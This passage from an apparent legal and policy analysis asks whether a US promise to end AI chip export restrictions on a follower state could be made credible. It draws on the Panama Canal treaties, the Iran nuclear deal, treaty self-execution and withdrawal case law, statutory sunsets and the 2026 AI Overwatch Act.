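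Nyarko likens the treaty to a "pinky promise", a sign that the United States is especially serious. But presidents may send easier promises to the Senate. Swaine thinks a president confident of approval may sometimes choose a treaty to avoid a quarrel with senators, and a promise with that much support might have lasted in any form. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the United States may readily ratify a treaty of unlimited length because it is vague and requires little change, as with many human rights treaties.

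The list is also a poor guide to whether the United States kept its word. An agreement drops off when the other side withdraws or when both sides replace it with a better one. It can stay on the list for years after one side starts violating it or everyone stops using it.

Koremenos's main objection, that Nyarko did not allow for how long the parties had meant their agreements to last, matters most for sunsets. Koremenos examined 76 agreements that included the United States and found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to cover matters whose future the parties could not predict. A fixed term can make such promises more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. Both sides could accept the quotas because they would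 expire, and by 1983 renegotiation had cut Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

An AI agreement that ended on its promised date would drop off the State Department's list, and under Nyarko's method it would count as less durable than one that governments kept renewing. Followers would prefer the agreement that ended on time, because they need the promise to last only until that date and the restriction to end then.

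### The Panama Canal

In the Panama Canal treaties, the United States promised to hand over something valuable to a weaker state in more than twenty years' time, which is the kind of promise that followers of a leading AI power would want. Riots in the American-run Canal Zone in 1964 killed more than 20 people and led to talks. Carter (1978) said in *Remarks on Senate Ratification of the Panama Canal Treaty* that the talks had lasted 14 years under four presidents. He and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties in September 1977. According to the US National Archives, one declared the canal permanently neutral, and the other set up joint control until 31 December 1999, when Panama would take over.

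The Panama Canal treaties were hard to pass. Ronald Reagan campaigned against them, and Senator Strom Thurmond said of the canal that "we bought and we paid for it", according to ADST, an archive of interviews with diplomats. Supporters won the votes they needed partly by making changes that spelled out the American right to defend the canal and gave American warships priority in an emergency. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that 76 senators co-sponsored these changes. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than necessary. The majority consisted of 52 Democrats and 16 Republicans, according to the encyclopedia article *Torrijos–Carter Treaties*.

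Much of the political damage from ratifying the Panama Canal treaties fell on senators, not on the president. In 1986, eight years after the vote, Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas still had to defend it against an opponent whose campaign called the treaties "a shameful event", though he won. Senators who accept this kind of damage show that they believe in an agreement, but that doesn't tell followers much about what future presidents intend.

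Later governments had several chances to break the promise. In 1979 the House of Representatives voted down the final version of the law needed to carry out the treaty, then passed it days before the treaty took effect. Reagan could have tried to withdraw after he became president in 1981. President George H. W. Bush had an even better chance after he invaded Panama in December 1989, since American troops controlled the country. Instead, he listed protecting the canal treaties among his reasons for invading, and a Panamanian became the canal's administrator in 1990, as the treaty required. Talks about keeping some American troops in Panama for an anti-drug centre collapsed in 1998, and the troops left. President Clinton's government completed the handover on 31 December 1999.

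In the inequality, B was small and r was large. The canal had lost much of its military value because the newest American aircraft carriers were too wide for it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaties. Breaking the promise would have risked sabotage and anger throughout Latin America. RealClearWorld's *History's Perspective on the Panama Canal Treaties* (2018) reports that Johnson, Nixon and Ford had all feared that the world saw American ownership as outdated colonialism. They held this view before ratification, just as the IMF's members had removed their restrictions before signing.

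The United States also kept the part of its control it valued most. When a reporter asked Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, what would happen if Panama closed the canal on the pretext of repairs, he answered that Washington would "close down the Panamanian government for repairs", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Fight Over Panama Canal Treaties*.

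The treaty's terms probably helped too. It set a single, clear date, so a breach would have been obvious, and it transferred control in stages. By 1999 Panamanians ran the canal, and keeping it would have meant taking it from them. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that his administration would reclaim the canal, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1978 Debate Over the Panama Canal Treaties* observed a year later that he had done little about it. A chip control is much easier to bring back, because the leading state can stop new sales at any time.

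### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Limits on how many centrifuges Iran could have, the machines that enrich uranium, would last ten years, and limits on how far it could enrich uranium and how much it could store would last 15. Sanctions were due to end in steps. Iran's position was much like that of a follower in an AI bargain, since it accepted restrictions immediately and relied on stronger states to let them expire.

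President Obama treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment and never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. His secretary of state, John Kerry, told a House committee that getting treaties through the Senate had become impossible. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that political commitments leave existing legal powers unchanged, though they may carry considerable moral weight. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement. In September, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed to end debate.

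On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, which his predecessor had made. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Relief from American sanctions depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months, so he could end it by not renewing them. One reason he gave for leaving was the deal's sunsets, its promises that restrictions on Iran would end.

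Iran exceeded the limits in stages from 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent. The remaining governments then had to decide what to do as each sunset arrived.

| Sunset set in 2015 | What was due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN arms embargo | It ended on time, after the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend it |
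| October 2023 | UN limits on Iran's missile activity, and remaining EU nuclear sanctions | The UN limits ended, but Britain, France, Germany and the EU kept their own sanctions |
| October 2025 | The Security Council resolution behind the deal, including the power to restore UN sanctions | Britain, France and Germany used the power first, and UN sanctions returned in late September |

In 2023 the Europeans justified keeping their sanctions by pointing to Iran's breaches. Iran answered that it had exceeded its limits because Washington had left the deal. Both statements were true, so a voter in Paris or Berlin could hardly have told from them who had broken the promise. The Europeans had stayed in the deal after Trump left and had tried for years to save it, but they still extended the restrictions when the sunset arrived.

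Any government still in the Iran nuclear deal could bring back UN sanctions without risking a veto, but only until the deal's last sunset on 18 October 2025. That deadline gave Britain, France and Germany a reason to act early. They started the 30-day process on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions and declared in October that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired. A sunset that takes away the power to punish a breach can prompt governments to use that power while they still have it. An AI agreement would run the same risk if its members could restore chip controls only until a fixed date.

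### What the two cases can show

Senate approval may not explain why the treaty held and the Iran deal collapsed, because the two also differed in political support. In 1978 there was enough support for a treaty, and that support might have sustained a weaker form of promise too. Obama's alternative to an executive agreement with Iran was probably no agreement at all, since a treaty would have needed 67 supporters and 58 senators wanted to advance a resolution against the deal.

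Holding on to the canal also became less valuable with time, while Iran's nuclear progress made the restrictions on Iran more valuable to the governments that had promised to end them. The value of AI chip controls could rise or fall. A control on one generation of chips loses value as newer chips overtake it, but a control that covers whatever chips are most advanced may gain value every year.

Other American agreements show that Senate approval is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a promise to be kept. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but the United States left it 30 years later. The Senate never voted on SALT II, yet the United States broadly kept to its limits until 1986, even though Reagan had campaigned against the treaty. The Soviet Union was also observing the limits, and could have expanded its arsenal if the United States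 had exceeded them.

The two cases show how a promise can survive a hostile successor. Reagan inherited a treaty with a fixed date, a handover already under way and a neighbour that could cause trouble. Trump inherited waivers that would lapse if he did nothing, and the other country could retaliate mainly by restarting the programme that the deal was meant to limit. In the United States, a breach by inaction needs no vote or new rule, which keeps l, the burden of the legal steps, close to zero. Followers could insist that relief from chip controls not depend on waivers that a president must keep renewing.

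The absence of a treaty, however, is weak evidence that a president is insincere. Von Stein suspects that the IMF was better at keeping out governments that would not comply than at persuading willing ones to sign. The Senate's two-thirds rule may have a similar effect on an AI sunset that benefits China, since a president who fully intended to lift the controls might still be unable to get 67 senators to vote for it.

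## How far a treaty binds the United States at home

Suppose a follower, party X, gets its sunset into a treaty that the Senate approves, and one article reads "Restrictions on party X end on 1 January 2035". The restrictions are BIS rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips to X. When the date arrives, the president wants to keep them. His legal burden, l in the inequality, depends on how American courts treat that article and on how easily he or Congress can escape it.

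### Whether the article works without a new law

A self-executing treaty has the force of a federal statute in American courts. Any other treaty binds the United States towards its partners but changes nothing in domestic law until Congress or an agency acts. The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land that Spain had granted before it ceded Florida. The treaty of cession provided that such grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should treat a treaty like a statute when it operates without legislation. If a party has only promised to do something, the legislature must carry out the promise before courts can apply it. He read "shall be ratified" as a promise, so the claimants lost.

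Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court looked at the Spanish text of the same article, in which the grants "shall remain ratified". Marshall now concluded that the treaty had confirmed them without legislation. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would probably have equally authoritative English and Chinese texts, so X's lawyers would need to check that both versions end the restrictions outright.

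The main modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. In 2004, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between countries, ruled that the United States had violated his treaty rights and those of 50 others, and owed them a review of their cases. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas six to three, according to Oxford University Press' *Medellín v. Texas*. Texas executed Medellín that August.

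Under the United Nations (UN) Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgments against it. The U.S. Supreme Court majority read this as a commitment to act later through the political branches. The Charter also lets a state take an ignored judgment to the Security Council, and the majority treated this diplomatic remedy as evidence that domestic courts were not meant to enforce the judgments. Finally, it gave great weight to the executive branch's view that the treaties created no enforceable domestic law.

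If negotiators set up a joint commission to hear complaints about late sunsets, a court could take this as a sign that diplomats should deal with breaches. Courts also give great weight to the executive branch's interpretation, and the executive would be the one trying to keep the restrictions. X could reduce these risks by asking the administration that signs the treaty to tell the Senate in writing that the article is self-executing. A later administration would then have to contradict its predecessor in court to argue otherwise.

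| Wording (invented) | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|
| "The United States undertakes to end its restrictions on party X by 1 January 2035" | A promise of future action, which judges leave to Congress and the president |
| "Restrictions on party X end on 1 January 2035" | Uncertain, because "end" suggests direct effect but the article doesn't identify the restrictions |
| "On 1 January 2035, licence requirements for exporting the chips in Annex A to party X cease to have effect in US law, without further legislation" | Probably self-executing, unless the Senate declares otherwise |

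American lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot spend public money or create a crime without legislation. Ending a licence requirement does neither, so a sunset avoids both limits.

Even if a treaty describes itself as self-executing, the Senate may declare that it is not. It did so in 2010 with two treaties that eased arms exports to Britain and Australia, despite the wording of their preambles, and Congress passed separate legislation to carry them out. Senators would be unlikely to give a treaty with China more domestic force than they gave treaties with two close allies.

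Some scholars reject the whole test. Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, argues that judges look for an intention the treaty makers never had. He thinks they should separate the question of what a treaty requires from the question of which part of the government must carry it out, and answer the second from the Constitution and statutes. For X, the second question would lead to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which puts the executive branch in charge of chip controls.

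If the article is not self-executing, l is close to zero. The BIS rules stay in force on 1 January 2035, and the president can break the promise by doing nothing, as Trump could with the Iran waivers. The Court held in *Medellín* that Bush could not turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law by memorandum, so even a president who wants to keep the promise could not use a memorandum to lift a control that Congress had written into a statute. If the article is self-executing, the rules lose their force on that date, and a president needs a legal way to restore them.

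### If Congress restores the control

Congress can override a self-executing treaty by passing a conflicting statute, because American courts apply whichever of the two is newer. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipowners argued that a 50-cent tax on each foreign passenger they landed violated earlier treaties. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change a treaty's effect in domestic law just as it could change one of its own acts.

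*Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) applied the same rule to trade. Importers had paid duty on sugar from the Dominican Republic while Hawaiian sugar entered free, and they relied on a treaty that promised Dominican goods equal treatment. The Court said that the later tariff law would prevail even if they had read the treaty correctly, and that a dissatisfied foreign government should complain to the president. It also endorsed an 1850s ruling in which a lower court refused to decide whether a tariff on Russian hemp broke a similar promise, holding that such promises were a matter for the political branches. A promise about chip licences is similar enough that a judge could reach the same conclusion.

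Congress can override a treaty without having that treaty in mind. Virginia had also failed to tell Angel Breard, a Paraguayan it sentenced to death, about his consular rights. In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a general 1996 law on prisoners' appeals took precedence over the consular treaty, which had bound the United States since 1969. Virginia executed him the same day, although the ICJ had asked for a delay.

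But judges avoid finding a conflict between a statute and a treaty where they can. Since the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804, they have assumed that Congress doesn't intend to violate international law if its words allow another meaning. *Cook v. United States* (1933) shows how much this assumption can protect a treaty. A 1924 treaty with Britain let American officers search British ships for smuggled alcohol only within an hour's sailing of the coast. In 1930 Congress re-enacted an older law that allowed searches up to 12 miles out. The Supreme Court held that the treaty still protected British ships, because Congress had not clearly said that it wanted to abandon the treaty.

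By that reasoning, if Congress merely renewed the general powers in the 2018 act after the sunset, BIS probably could not use them to bring back the controls on X. A clause that named X and the chips would override the treaty at once. The AI Overwatch Act's bar on Blackwell sales to China is such a clause. Congress can put one in the defence bill it passes every year, so the clause doesn't need a majority of its own.

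The size of l at this step therefore depends on what Congress wants. In the earlier 12-year example, with everything else unchanged, l would have to be about 53 instead of 25 for the successor to keep the promise. A president might lose that much by pushing a new statute through an unwilling Congress, but would lose almost nothing by accepting a clause that Congress was eager to add.

Overriding the treaty in domestic law does not excuse the breach under international law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. X could suspend its own obligations in response to a serious breach, and could go to an international court if the treaty provided for that. If X won and the United States ignored the judgment,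 X could ask the Security Council to act, but the United States has a veto there. All of this affects r, the harm from the foreign response, but not l.

### Who could sue

X itself would be in a weak position to sue. Paraguay sued Virginia's officials over Breard, and the Supreme Court doubted that the consular treaty gave a foreign state any such right. A suit against the federal government needs Congress's permission. The Administrative Procedure Act gives that permission for most complaints about agencies, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the first act's provisions on judicial review.

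A buyer in X would have lost the chips it ordered, but the majority in *Medellín* started from the presumption that treaties don't give private persons rights they can enforce in American courts. The buyer could sue the American seller for failing to deliver, though export contracts usually excuse a seller who cannot get a licence.

An American exporter has the best claim to standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show a specific injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. This requirement has been a problem for opponents of Trump's decision to leave the UN climate convention. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, reports that Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, thinks no single person can easily claim an unusual harm from climate change because everybody suffers from it. A chip company with a cancelled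 order can show a specific injury. The importers in *Whitney* got a ruling because they had paid the duty and wanted it back.

The exporter would still have to get around the exemption in the 2018 act. Judges make a narrow exception when officials plainly exceed their powers, and a company might argue that BIS has no power to enforce a rule that a treaty has ended. It could instead ship the chips without a licence and raise the treaty in its defence. That defence worked for the captain in *Cook* when the government tried to fine him. But a wilful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test an article that a court may find isn't self-executing.

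If a judge heard the case, the government would argue that national security required the control, and might support this with secret evidence. American judges rarely second-guess such claims. Their deference would matter less if the treaty allowed no exceptions, because the judge would only have to check whether the sunset date had passed. An article that let each party keep restrictions it "considers necessary" for its security would leave the exporter almost nothing to argue. X should try to keep that phrase out, though Washington might refuse to sign without it.

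A court might also decline the case as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. If the exporter won, it would probably get an order ending the licence requirement but no compensation, and the case could take years while the control stayed in force. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore adds little to l, because the government would face only some legal work and a small chance of losing after several more years of the restriction.

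### If the president leaves the treaty

If a president can withdraw from the treaty, he does not need to fight over the article. The Constitution sets out how to approve treaties but not how to end them. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without a majority opinion. Four justices called it a political question, and a fifth thought it premature because Congress had not yet confronted the president. A suit over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also failed (Nevitt and Patel 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*).

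Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties to escape foreign claims. In 2005, a year after the United States lost the case over Medellín and the other Mexicans, Bush withdrew from the protocol that had given the ICJ authority over the case. In 2018 Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty, which the Senate had approved, to challenge the sanctions Trump had restored. On the day the ICJ ordered the United States to ease some of them, the administration announced it was ending the treaty.

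The latest example is the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of all the international agreements and organisations to which the United States belonged. In January 2026 he announced that it would leave more than 60 of them, including the convention. The United Nations (2026) recorded the withdrawal on 27 February, to take effect a year later. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, was considering a lawsuit (Volcovici 2026, *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*). Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Schonhardt that if anyone had standing, he expected judges to call the matter a political question or side with Trump.

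Most legal scholars accept that a president may withdraw from a treaty on his own, within limits. Under the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2018, he may do so if the withdrawal complies with international law and Congress has set no limits beforehand. Koh disagrees and proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would need the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate. Nevitt and Patel find the idea compelling but point out that no court has adopted it.

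Section 1250A of the defence act for fiscal year 2024 bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the only statute of its kind. In April 2026 Trump said that American membership was "beyond reconsideration" because allies had not helped to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Military Times' *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026) reports that the two senators who lead the Senate's NATO group answered the next day that Congress would not allow a withdrawal.

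Nobody knows whether the NATO bar would stop a president from withdrawing. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over its members' territory. The administration withdrew in 2020 without complying, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive authority. In *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, a report for Congress, Sokol (2026) finds no sign that any earlier administration had claimed exclusive power. Sokol concludes that both sides would have arguments in a dispute over NATO because no precedent controls the question. Nevitt and Patel think a court is very unlikely to rule on it.

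Since *Goldwater*, the Supreme Court has been more willing to rule on disputes of this kind. In 2012 it held that courts could decide whether Congress may require passports to list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem, rejecting the argument that this was a political question. But the president won the case in 2015 because the Court found that he alone can recognise foreign states. A bar on withdrawal would help X if the Court heard a dispute over it and concluded that the president shares with Congress the power to leave treaties.

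Some members of Congress evidently want more than Section 1250A. In September 2026 Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act. Under the bill, any step towards withdrawing from NATO would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*). NATO has defenders in both parties, while X might have none. X's best opportunity would be the original vote on the treaty, when the Senate could make its consent conditional on a say in any withdrawal. This would need no separate statute, but senators reluctant to help X might refuse.

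Notice periods also protect X a little. If the treaty copied the climate convention's one-year period, the president would have to give notice by the end of 2033 for withdrawal to take effect before the sunset. If he waited until December 2034, the United States would owe X almost a year of unrestricted sales, and X could stockpile chips that would remain useful for years. X could also ask for a survival clause, which keeps some obligations in force after a party leaves. Many investment treaties have one that protects existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends.

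Without such protections, l is at most the trouble of sending a letter and waiting a year, however well the drafters worded the article, because a president can withdraw instead of taking the more difficult routes. A later president could probably rejoin without another Senate vote, since Nevitt and Patel reason that the original consent remains valid. Under the climate convention, rejoining would take 90 days. X would then have the promise again, but only until another president decided to leave.

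## Writing a sunset into a statute

A president can leave a treaty by sending a letter but can't repeal an act of Congress that way. A follower might therefore ask the leader to write the promised sunset into a federal statute. How much this protects the follower depends on what happens if nobody acts by the promised date.

### Who must act to keep the restriction

Suppose again that chip restrictions on party X are due to end on 1 January 2035. Congress could write this into law in several ways. Some use a joint resolution, which becomes law once both houses pass it and the president signs it.

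| What the statute provides | How the government can break the promise | Votes needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction lapses on the date | Congress passes a law to continue it | A majority in both houses if the president signs, two thirds if he vetoes |
| The restriction ends unless Congress objects by joint resolution | Congress passes the resolution | The same |
| BIS must lift the restriction by the date | BIS misses the deadline | None |
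| BIS may lift the restriction | BIS leaves it in place | None |
| BIS may lift it after certifying that this is safe | The responsible official doesn't sign | None |
| BIS may lift it after Congress approves | Either house votes no or never votes | None |

If every member votes, passing an extension takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, though the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate first. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. An automatic lapse therefore protects X well as long as the president or 41 senators want to keep the promise. But supporters of the restriction can put an extension in the annual defence bill, as Congress did in December 2023 for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance power that would have expired at the end of the month.

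A duty to lift the restriction looks just as firm on paper, but if BIS missed the deadline, an exporter could do little unless Congress also removed the Export Control Reform Act's limits on judicial review. If BIS merely has the power to lift the restriction, it can legally leave it in place. A certification requirement gives officials a respectable reason to leave it in place, since they can say they aren't yet sure that lifting it is safe.

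Requiring Congress to approve ending the restriction is worse for X than letting Congress object. Under the first rule, 41 senators can keep the restriction by refusing to end debate, and a House speaker can keep it by never scheduling a vote. Congress used the second rule to close military bases, which members had fought to save in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and once the president approved it, the list took effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it, which Congress never did.

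Congress can't let one house decide whether the restriction continues. American immigration law once let either house overturn the attorney general's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay, and in 1975 the House did this to Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held this veto unconstitutional, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The Court removed the veto from the law but left the attorney general's power in place. If X's statute let the president prolong the restriction unless one house objected, a court might likewise strike out the veto and leave the president free to prolong the restriction alone.

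### What one Congress can promise for the next

Congress can reverse even an automatic lapse. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice Marshall accepted the principle that one legislature cannot limit the powers of its successors. If the statute for X required a two-thirds vote to bring the restriction back, a later Congress could ignore that clause and pass an ordinary law. Congress could instead put the two-thirds requirement in its rules of procedure, but the Constitution lets each house set its own rules, so a later majority could drop the requirement.

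Marshall added that repealing a law doesn't undo rights people have already acquired under it. Georgia's legislature had sold land in a corrupt deal, and the next legislature tried to cancel the sale. The Court protected a later buyer.

Contracts with the government can have a similar effect. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count the gap between a failing bank's debts and its assets towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this arrangement in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three institutions that sued in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government owed them damages. According to the main opinion, the regulators had agreed that the government would bear the cost if the law changed, not that Congress would leave the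 law alone. The third institution, Glendale Federal, eventually recovered about $381 million.

The United States could sign similar contracts with chip buyers in X, promising to pay them if they could not get licences for certain chips by 2035. Congress could still extend the restriction, but the government would have to pay. The contracts would also cover disguised breaches, because the government would owe the money if the licences did not arrive, whatever it called the new rule. In the earlier 12-year example, the successor government would lose about 53 from a disguised breach and gain 101 from keeping the control. The damages would have to hurt it by another 48 or so to make it keep the promise.

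Because of the power shift problem, X should ask for damages that rise with the price of computing power. The contracts would also need Congress's approval, since officials generally can't promise open-ended payments on their own authority. Members who oppose selling chips to China would probably object even more to paying Chinese companies for undelivered chips. The government might also escape liability by arguing that it had passed a general public measure that affected its contracts only incidentally. That argument failed in *Winstar*, but it might succeed for a broad national security control.

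### The export law that lapsed while its controls continued

The Export Administration Act of 1979, which governed exports of civilian goods with military uses, had an expiry date and lapsed on 30 September 1990. Its controls stayed in force because President George H. W. Bush declared a national emergency the same day and ordered them to continue. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict trade to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Reagan had done the same during shorter lapses in the 1980s.

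| The act lapsed | The president kept the controls with | Congress restored a statutory basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1990 | Executive Order 12730 (George H. W. Bush) | March 1993 |
| 20 August 1994 | Executive Order 12924 (Clinton) | November 2000 |
| 20 August 2001 | Executive Order 13222 (George W. Bush) | August 2018, with the Export Control Reform Act |

The 1979 act was in force for only about two of those 28 years. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but renewal takes only a published notice, and presidents issued one every year. The orders of 1994 and 2001 cited the act's expiry as part of the emergency. In 2003 a federal appeals court let the Commerce Department keep licence records secret under a confidentiality clause of the lapsed act, reasoning that the emergency order had preserved the clause.

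Emergency powers also helped the president in dealing with Congress. In November 1990 Bush vetoed a new export law, mainly because it would have forced him to punish foreign companies and governments over chemical weapons. He could reject Congress's terms without losing general export controls because he could keep those controls in place under emergency powers.

This record is weaker evidence about a promised sunset than it first appears. Congress had let the act expire because it couldn't agree on a replacement, and few members wanted the controls to end. Nobody abroad had given anything up in return for the expiry date. A president who used emergency powers to continue a restriction Congress had deliberately ended would be on weaker legal ground, because courts are most sceptical when a president acts against the expressed will of Congress.

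The Supreme Court narrowed the 1977 law in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding six to three that a president's power to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not include the power to impose tariffs. This changes little for chip controls, because the same law expressly lets the president prohibit exports of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The ruling might still help an exporter a little, because three of the six justices also relied on the idea that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim powers of great economic importance. An exporter could argue that a president who revives a ban Congress had ended claims such a power.

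Model weights might be harder to control under the 1977 law because it exempts "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Whether weights count as informational materials is unsettled.

Today, if a separate chip statute lapsed, BIS could keep refusing licences without an emergency, because its general powers under the 2018 act have no expiry date. A sunset for X would therefore have to end the restriction and also bar the government from using the 2018 act, the 1977 act or any other existing law to impose an equivalent one, so that only Congress could bring it back.

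### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for China to buy Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would limit such sales even if a president wanted to allow them. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the vote was 42 to 2, with one member voting present. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that described the bill as a limit on the president's authority.

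Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced their own version in April, and by July the act was in the Senate's defence bill. It gained support after a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat in line to succeed him in January 2027, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

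In early December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the act in the defence bill, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported. Both houses still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century, and negotiators had not yet released the final text. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had changed little in the final negotiations, but the versions Congress had already published differ on the points that matter for a sunset.

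| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 | Senate defence bill, as its sponsor described it in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most advanced chips | No end date | No end date | 18 months |
| Licences for less advanced chips | Certification, then a 30-day wait | Certification, then a 30-day wait in which Congress may block the sale | Certification to Congress |

#### Whether the ban ends by itself

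The ban in the April text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, covers data-centre chips with a total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, of 21,000 or more. This includes Blackwell chips but not the H200. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell a banned chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. The ban would also cover any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a score of 4,800 or more, so companies could not design a slightly weaker chip for China, as Nvidia had done before. But the ban would also tighten with time, because it would cover each new generation of chips while the H200 became obsolete.

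Neither the April text nor the June one, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the ban an end date. BIS could loosen the ban by changing the thresholds, but only from 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS would also have to consult two congressional committees, win a majority vote among the agencies that review export licences, and find that the change would not harm national security. The ban would continue after two years unless officials chose to relax it, though Roll Call reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, described the January version as stopping Blackwell sales for at least two years.

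The 24 months would start only when Commerce submitted its strategy, and neither text sets a deadline for that. BIS would have to refuse all licences for H200-class chips too until 14 days after the submission. An administration eager to sell would submit the strategy quickly, but one that wanted the freeze to continue could delay. Followers should be wary of any sunset period that begins only when the government that promised it submits a report.

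The later version appears to have a fixed term. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes the act as affirming Trump's existing ban on selling the most advanced chips and extending it for 18 months. Eastland's wording is "at least 18 months", which leaves open whether the ban would then lapse or become easier to change. If the period runs from a signing in late December 2026, it ends in June 2028, and the decision would return to Trump about seven months before he leaves office. Under the earlier texts, BIS could not have loosened the thresholds before about January 2029, when his term ends.

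Even if the ban lapsed in June 2028, sales would not automatically begin. Exporters would still need licences, and BIS could keep the restriction in place past the statute's sunset by refusing them, without a vote in Congress.

Congress could also extend the ban itself. The defence bill for the following year would normally pass in December 2027, six months before the ban expired. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. To override a veto, the Democrats would need 11 more senators and 31 more representatives if everyone voted. The committee's 42–2 vote suggests that they could find many of those votes. They might not face a veto, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips.

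An American president who promised Beijing an earlier end could not deliver it alone, because the published texts contain no waiver. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, defends this because he thinks no plausible emergency would require selling advanced chips to an adversary. But he worries that legislative inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone. He sees a strong case for having Congress review sales of the most advanced chips one by one instead, as it does for arms. For a follower, that would be a better starting point than an open-ended ban, because a president who meant to keep a promise could lift the restriction unless Congress had the votes to stop him.

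#### What Congress could do about a licence

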